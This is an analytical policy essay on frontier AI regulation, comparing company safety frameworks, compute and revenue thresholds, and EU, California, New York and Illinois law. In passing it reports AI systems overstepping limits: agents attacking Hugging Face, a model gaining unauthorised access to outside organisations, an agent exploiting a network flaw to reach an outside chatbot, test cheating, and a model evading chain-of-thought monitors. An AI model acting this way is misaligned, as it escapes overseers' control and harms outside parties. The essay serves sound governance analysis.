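Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans are further apart for novel weapons. Anthropic recommends that even a well-funded team should be unlikely to defeat the safeguards or steal the weights. This would probably require roughly Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND that is meant to stop most operations by the world's most capable hacking groups. For its own part, Anthropic plans to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers about the threat. Crossing the threshold would therefore add to Anthropic's duties without necessarily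 raising them to the level that Anthropic thinks the danger calls for.

The threshold for sabotage covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. It applies once such a system could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Anthropic promises to report on its systems' capabilities, their behaviour and how it monitors them. For the industry as a whole, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that no such sabotage will happen. Early on, that argument might rest on what the system cannot do. Later it would need evidence from monitoring, limits on access and tests of whether the system tends to deceive people.

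The threshold for automated research is the hardest to interpret. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also considers it met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation is plausibly a major cause. Because expected progress counts, Anthropic could announce in November that it had reached a threshold based on models it had not yet built.

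Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If developers use three times as much compute in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold increase, rather than an 18-fold one.

Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, AI tools could speed up research dramatically without crossing the threshold if overall progress did not accelerate. For example, if progress would have slowed to a third of its usual pace without AI, and AI kept it at the usual pace, the tools would have tripled the pace of research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic chose this test because it wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue. The choice is defensible,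 but it makes the duty depend on the pace of a whole field, which a capability evaluation of one model cannot determine.

Once a model has crossed this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and tests of how its models tend to behave. It again recommends a stricter standard for the industry, with internal controls that stop even the most privileged insiders, including the chief executive, from using a model to help cause a catastrophe.

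Anthropic has also moved away from listing safeguards in advance, because it found such lists too rigid. Its recommendations now mostly describe the argument a developer should be able to make, such as a strong case that small teams could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Developers can then adopt better safeguards as they become available. But Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument, and it thinks third parties should ultimately judge. Until they do, this kind of rule fixes when the duty begins but leaves much of what it requires as open to interpretation as "reasonable care".

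### What OpenAI did when its safeguards were not ready

OpenAI's framework is the clearest about what a company must do when its safeguards are late. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 of the framework does not include that standard, but in April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

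On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, it acted before it was certain, pausing work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and beginning to monitor every use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown, also in response to the attack on Hugging Face. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Some smaller training and testing continued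 under the new controls.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra had refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden cyber help in one test set, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56 per cent of these tests and Astra in none. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first announced that the model might be Critical.

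The threshold clearly changed what OpenAI did, at considerable expense, but it is hard to tell whether the company followed its instruction to halt. It stopped part of Astra's development and continued the rest in environments that it considered secure enough. That may have been a sensible way to build and test safeguards, since they are difficult to test without running the model. Outsiders could have judged this better if OpenAI had published its Critical standard before applying it.

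One of the safeguards also became less dependable as the model improved. OpenAI monitors a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, for signs of misconduct. According to OpenAI, Astra was better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra was, if anything, less inclined to break safety restrictions in ordinary use. Still, when a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer may need to replace safeguards that worked before.

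The attack on Hugging Face exposed a different gap. An internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible. It was similar in scale to Sol, which the company had rated High, but the framework's strictest rules for development applied only at Critical. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In August the company began requiring monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol undergoes reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. This is also a capability threshold, but it uses a known model as the measure instead of describing a dangerous task.

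Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI itself announced only that it would "evolve" the document. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, which would leave version 2 in force.

OpenAI published a separate account of its safeguards on 18 November, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarised in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The account divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and release to customers. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Once staff use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's behaviour and on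 classifiers. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

The new controls had already been tested on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the work. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was in that category, the response was far too slow. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two further barriers. It has also built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, although people must still decide when to give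 the order.

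## The view that statutes should fix the line

OpenAI decided for itself when to stop training after that incident and when to resume, using a framework it had written and could change. Supporters of statutory thresholds think a legislature should at least decide which developers owe extra duties, so that a company cannot escape them by revising its policy or never adopting one.

### The case for a public threshold

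A statute binds companies that would not take precautions voluntarily. When California passed SB 53, its law on frontier AI, in September 2025, the leading developers had already published safety frameworks. But the legislature found that some developers' reporting was too patchy to protect the public, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A company that already takes precautions may also welcome a law that makes its rivals pay for precautions too.

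A public threshold also makes it harder for a company to decide that the rules don't apply to it, as many did under New York's earlier AI policy. But the threshold has this effect only if outsiders can check whether a company meets it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider such outside verification when it recommends changes to the law's definitions each year. The department must also favour simple definitions that a developer can apply before it starts training.

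These criteria help compare the four kinds of threshold that Bommasani and colleagues distinguish, which are based on the developer, the cost, the model or its impact. Only revenue and compute can be known before training. Revenue is also easy to check from audited accounts, but it reveals little about the model. Compute is harder for outsiders to check because the developer and its cloud provider hold the records. Evaluations of the model come closest to measuring the danger itself, but two competent testers may disagree. A threshold based on the number of users would miss a model that does damage during testing, before it has any users.

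Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that suits the policy's purpose. They also want lawmakers to be able to adjust the number and replace the measure itself as technology changes. So far, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly chosen compute as the measure, sometimes combined with revenue.

### Europe's line at 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", in the words of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing. Anyone who offers such a model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer has further duties if its model poses "systemic risk", which mainly means having "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

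Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider:

- the number of weights, the training data and the compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
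- benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools
- the number of users, with a presumption of wide reach at 10,000 registered business users in the EU

A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, or after it learns that the model will. It can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that the model is an exception because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply.

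The compute figure is fixed, but the definition behind it changes as the technology advances. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have been among the most advanced in 2023. By late 2026 it would probably be far behind, so its developer would have a good argument that its capabilities no longer match those of the leading models. As the figure ages, developers will be able to make that argument more often, and the Commission will have to respond more often.

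Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and the computers they run on. These duties are broad, so the EU had independent experts write a more detailed Code of Practice. The code, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets its duties. In 2025, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

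Signatories to the safety chapter must write a safety framework that defines tiers of risk by what a model can do, and send the Commission a report on each model. The EU uses a public compute threshold to decide which companies need a framework, and those companies propose the capability thresholds in it. But the Commission can evaluate a model itself and demand stronger precautions.

### Enforcement since August 2026

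The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can now inspect models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

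The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. In September, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

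Two incidents from earlier in the summer became the first test of these powers: OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and asked for more, according to a Euronews story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November, it was still asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. It does not appear to have fined anyone or restricted a model by early December.

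Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the EU market, and OpenAI did not plan to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. A compute threshold could easily include such a model, but only if the law also applies before release.

The Commission may also lack the staff to check what developers tell it. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warned that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and evaluation results. Until it can,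 a company that misreports its compute might avoid the extra duties for some time.

### California's two conditions

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets two thresholds. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

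The compute total includes later training as well as the original run. If a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train a model on text and another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is over the line. Counting only the text training would leave it below the line. This matters because developers can add a great deal of capability after the original run.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, on matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

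A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages danger from models used only inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send the state a summary of its assessments of that danger. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

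Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Information does not count if people could already get it in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's model gives it too. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 has a similar effect.

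SB 53 makes a company's voluntary safety commitments legally binding, but the company still decides what to commit to. It can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, and SB 53 would probably still allow that kind of change. The legislature wrote that safety would partly depend on developers "taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. That describes a duty that scales with capability, but the Attorney General can't enforce it because it appears only in the law's findings.

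The revenue condition leaves another gap. Suppose a start-up has raised $5 billion from investors, sold nothing and trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. It would be a frontier developer but would not need a safety framework. If it failed to report an incident, it would break the law without risking the $1 million penalty, which applies only to large frontier developers. Its model could be as dangerous as any other. It is reasonable to require more paperwork from companies that can afford it, but lack of revenue is a poor reason to excuse a company from precautions against a danger it has created.

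The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. Most of its categories require death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Even then, the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test and apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI could dispute whether this law required it to report the attack.

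SB 53 was stricter in draft. One version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted law has no audit requirement. A later California Legislature analysis records that the maximum penalty was cut from $10 million to $1 million.

### New York's retreat and Illinois's audits

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the versions.

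The original act covered a model if its developer had used more than 10²⁶ operations and spent over $100 million on compute. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on a frontier model's outputs, because this can produce a capable model with much less computing. The amended act replaces the cost condition and the distillation rule with California's two thresholds. The start-up with $5 billion and no sales would have been a "large developer" under the original test if it had spent enough on compute, but it is not one under the amended act.

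The amendment also removed a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban was the act's closest equivalent to a sliding standard, and it would have let the state challenge a release even if the company had followed its own framework. The amendment also dropped the yearly outside audit requirement and the special protection for whistleblowers.

In some ways New York remains stricter than California. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Large frontier developers may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing details of their ownership and contacts. They must also pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can make further rules.

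| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue condition for the fullest duties | None | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Who sets capability thresholds | The developer, but the Commission can challenge its judgement | The developer | The developer |
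| Time to report a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to follow the EU's systemic-risk rules but neither state law. For a company well above both compute thresholds with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest European fine would be several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation.

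Illinois adopted an audit requirement that New York had dropped. When its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The duties to have a framework and an audit begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that auditors will check whether a company meets its own standards. A company with weak standards could therefore pass easily.

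The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would bring back yearly checks by outside verifiers. The verifiers would also point out where a framework was too vague to judge, which would help when a company had promised very little. From 2029, developers could use only state-accredited verifiers.

### Whether the numbers have moved

New York changed its test before anyone had to comply with it. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP do not appear to have changed as of early December 2026, although the EU amended other parts of the AI Act in July.

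The Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament. In 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a way to rebut the presumption, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. In February 2026, the Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026)). By April, it had not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold.

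Raising the threshold tenfold would let a unit of 36 people concentrate on fewer models. It would also exempt every model between the old and new thresholds from the presumption, including some that could be more dangerous than anything available when legislators chose 10²⁵. The Commission could still designate those models individually, but it would have to find them and justify each decision.

California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It can only advise, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to change the definitions. In SB 53, legislators acknowledged that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks too. A threshold that always rose with the frontier would exclude those models.

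### Federal power without a published line

The US government has recently acted against particular models without a public threshold. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

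The government could act within days, far faster than a legislature could write a rule for a new danger. But a developer cannot prepare for a standard it has not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials would treat a rival's model the same way. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Supporters of statutes could reasonably cite this as evidence that officials may apply a secret line if statutes don't set a public one.

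### Testing models like aircraft

Anthropic had itself asked for binding federal rules that month. Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should regulate frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk.

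Under this scheme, compute would determine which models need a thorough test, and their measured capabilities and safeguards would then help determine whether the public could use them. Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, 12 of them above the compute line, and each test costs $3 million. Testing all 200 would cost $600 million, while testing only the 12 would cost $36 million. The scheme would still miss a dangerous model below the line.

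Amodei previously favoured transparency laws because, in 2023 and 2024, it was unclear how AI's risks would appear or how to test for them. He changed his mind as the risks became clearer, especially after Claude Mythos Preview demonstrated its ability in cybersecurity. He thinks even stricter rules may become necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear weapons material more than it resembles aircraft. On this view, legislators should set a threshold within the regulatory system and also tighten the whole system as capabilities grow.

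Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the White House has urged Congress to override them.

The proposals differ in how much they would require before anyone identifies a danger. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, even if the regulator has found no danger. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which might let them see a danger during training. It would also make developers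 liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, long enough for developers to release several new generations of models.

### Whether the rules favour incumbents

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Compliance costs would fall harder on smaller companies. If testing and audits cost $5 million a year, they take about 0.8 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $600 million, but less than 0.02 per cent if it earns $30 billion. Leading companies also already have safety teams and frameworks, and regulators tend to borrow from existing practice. SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to describe how they incorporate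 "industry-consensus best practices", and the largest companies will have much influence over that consensus.

Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to examine its proposal carefully, but it does not make the proposal wrong. The objection seems weak against the state laws because they exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from the most demanding duties. Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is also expensive. Under New York's original test, a frontier model cost more than $100 million in compute, so a $5 million compliance bill would have added less than 5 per cent to that cost. That proportion will rise as computing gets cheaper, which is a good reason to keep reviewing the threshold.

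Approval before release is more likely to protect incumbents. If a regulator takes three months to test a model, a company with other products can keep selling them, while a start-up with one model earns nothing. Officials could also delay a company they dislike. Amodei would let the regulator block releases only for the four named risks, and would add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A firm deadline would also help if the regulator had enough staff to meet it. New York will divide the cost of its new office among large frontier developers, so smaller ones will not have to pay. A federal regulator could fund its testing the same way, but a start-up could still run out of money while its only model waited to be tested.

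## The views that graded duties on models are the wrong tool

A regulator that wants to test every new frontier model before release has to decide what counts as a new model. Developers retrain old models, combine them and connect them to other software, and it may not be obvious when the result is a new model. Some critics take problems like this as a sign that lawmakers should not attach graded duties to models. Some of them would regulate the company instead, others would regulate what people do with AI while society strengthens its defences, and others would limit capability itself.

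### Covering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Dean Ball is a policy analyst who joined the White House's science and technology office after co-writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is the Yale professor who defends negligence law. Their sample rule would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and lawmakers could instead count only spending on compute.

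The main argument for these views is that many dangers at a frontier company do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method and use it to build powerful models of its own. An employee might sabotage the systems the company relies on for safety. Or a company might have a very capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Each could look acceptable in its own tests, but the two could be dangerous together. The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument, since it happened partly because OpenAI was not monitoring an internal model it never planned to release.

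Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet training it almost certainly took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Models like o1 also do better when they have longer to think, which doesn't add to their training compute. A developer might also use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed training run from a saved copy, and two states could disagree about whether to count that compute.

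If a law based extra duties on a dangerous capability instead of on compute, a developer would have a reason not to test for that capability, because finding it would trigger the duties. Ramakrishnan has the same worry about lawsuits. A trigger based on spending removes this incentive, because the developer is covered whatever its tests find.

The paper does not choose among the duties that could follow, partly because its two authors may disagree about them. The lightest law would require a company to report regularly whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or running. Between reports, the company would have to disclose any decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk, whether it called the result a new model or an update. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors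 for the riskiest decisions. The strictest might resemble the rules for nuclear power plants, with operating licences and continuous inspections.

Under this view, a company's research spending triggers the duty, rather than the capability of its models. Spending is still linked to capability in another sense, because a research budget is a rough measure of what a company can do. Model capability also matters once a company is covered, since much of what it has to report is what its models can do. In one respect, spending is a better trigger than the revenue condition in California's SB 53, because the start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales would be covered as soon as it planned to spend $1 billion in a year.

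California's SB 53 is already partly a law of this kind. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a mixed design in which training one model above 10²⁶ FLOP brings the whole company under the rules, and they think it could be a sensible intermediate step. SB 53, which California adopted two months after their paper appeared, has a similar design.

The rule's weakness is that it can miss a small firm with a dangerous model. Suppose a company spends $300 million, mostly on copying published methods, and releases the weights of a model that can help novices make a biological weapon. The sample rule would not cover that company, but it would cover one that spends $1.5 billion and produces a mediocre chatbot.

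Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for large developers may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely, but they argue that such rules would still be necessary because the most advanced companies would be the first to encounter new dangers, such as a model that deceives its developers during training. If only a manageable number of smaller firms had dangerous models, a separate set of rules might cover those firms. If the models spread further, governments might have to restrict who can possess a powerful model, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and they admit that they have no "very good answer" for models behind the frontier.

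That is a serious gap, because the duty not to endanger others depends on the danger, not the budget. Negligence law would fill part of it, since it has no spending threshold, but a court would normally act only after the weapon had hurt someone. Companies might also try to stay under the threshold by dividing their spending among subsidiaries, but this seems easier to deal with. Bank regulators already treat firms under common control as one, and so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt to split one up would be easy to notice.

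Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that a lapse inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, which seldom happens to a pill after it leaves the factory. AI companies do seem more like banks in this respect. But Silicon Valley Bank's total assets gave little indication of how fragile it was, and research spending may be an equally poor guide to how carelessly a developer works. Regulators can use spending to decide which developers to examine, and they still need enough skilled people to examine them.

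### Regulating uses and strengthening defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, deny that safety is a property of a model. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks someone into giving away a password. A request for a persuasive email often doesn't reveal whether it comes from a marketer or a thief. A model that refuses all such requests is useless to the marketer. Email filters, login checks and banks' fraud controls are better placed to stop the thief, and they work whichever model wrote the message.

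Ball and Ramakrishnan largely share this premise. They write that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se" and that safety usually depends on the systems and processes around the model. They conclude that the law should regulate the companies that build most of those systems. Narayanan and Kapoor focus more on people and institutions outside those companies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they make resilience their overarching approach to catastrophic risks, meaning that society should be able to withstand misuse and accidents and recover from them. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty about AI as a major policy goal, and they warn that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse.

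They extended the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), writing that they should have been clearer that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. They argue that institutions will have to adapt quickly to unforeseen effects and should not rely on "the false comfort of prediction". A capability threshold relies partly on prediction, because someone has to guess in advance which abilities will be dangerous.

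Their 2026 essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, criticises what they call nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. They call it brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. In an invented example, five companies have models that can find serious software flaws, and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping that ability away from criminals for a year. The chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. A hospital, meanwhile, has three independent defences, each of which stops 70 per cent of attacks. Even if criminals get one of the models, only 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, of their attacks get through. The defences would have to be independent, though, and a much better model might weaken all three at once.

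In law, this approach means regulating how AI is used. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans would be legally responsible for those decisions, no matter who made the model. Koonin (2026), of Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that regulating applications within a country is already under way and broadly feasible. He thinks restraining development at the global frontier is much harder, partly because governments cannot verify compliance as they did with earlier technologies that had both civilian and military uses.

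Rules on uses can still be a heavy burden. Texas bill HB 1709, which legislators were considering until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs, insurance or other services. The duties would have applied to businesses that used these systems as well as those that made them. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that social media algorithms help decide who sees a job advertisement, so a firm might have had to write an assessment before posting an advertisement. Lawmakers could fix much of this by defining the covered systems more narrowly.

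A harder problem is that some dangers arise before anyone uses the model. If a model learns in training to deceive people, its users generally can't detect this and may be its victims. A rule about uses would also have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a developer's own test. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may be gradual at first and then speed up, so slow change so far does not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. Its author thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right anyway, because an abnormal technology makes strong defences more urgent.

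Narayanan gave a partial answer in a 2026 note about a chart of how much of Anthropic's work AI now does. He expects people to remain a bottleneck even when AI can do every well-specified task, because they will still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He welcomes this because it gives people points where they can check what the AI is doing. But he accepts that this could change if AI systems built their own successors in a closed loop. He thinks that loop is arguably a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute or harm thresholds.

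That is a significant concession to people who worry about development itself, although it restricts a way of working rather than a level of capability. It does not cover a model that becomes dangerous in training while people are still supervising the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that unless policymakers invest heavily in resilience, governments may be forced into extraordinary measures that are "more onerous and less effective".

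This view differs from a capability-scaled duty mostly in who owes the extra care. As models improve, email providers, hospitals and governments have to do more, so a duty still grows with capability, but much of it falls on people who did not build the models. In Ruth's case, this is like teaching the local children to swim. Lessons would protect them from other ponds too, but Ruth would still have to put up a fence. Defences also take time to build, and in the meantime someone has to keep a dangerous ability out of attackers' hands, which usually only the developer can do.

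### Capping capability

A duty to add safeguards works only if good enough safeguards exist or someone can invent them in time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three abilities that safe development needs: making new capabilities safe, judging how risky they are, and holding development back when necessary, which he calls "capability restraint". Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was giving his own views. Safety frameworks rely mainly on safeguards and evaluations, and people who expect these measures to fail want much more restraint.

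Some of the most pessimistic work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in early 2025. MIRI published the review as its authors' own opinion.

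They complain that the companies list the dangers they can foresee, guard against each one and never estimate the total. Suppose a company tracks four dangers and believes that its safeguards leave a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe from each, or about 0.4 per cent altogether. If dangers that nobody has listed add another 2 per cent, the total is about 2.4 per cent. Reporting only the listed dangers would then leave out most of the risk, and better safeguards against them could remove at most a sixth of it.

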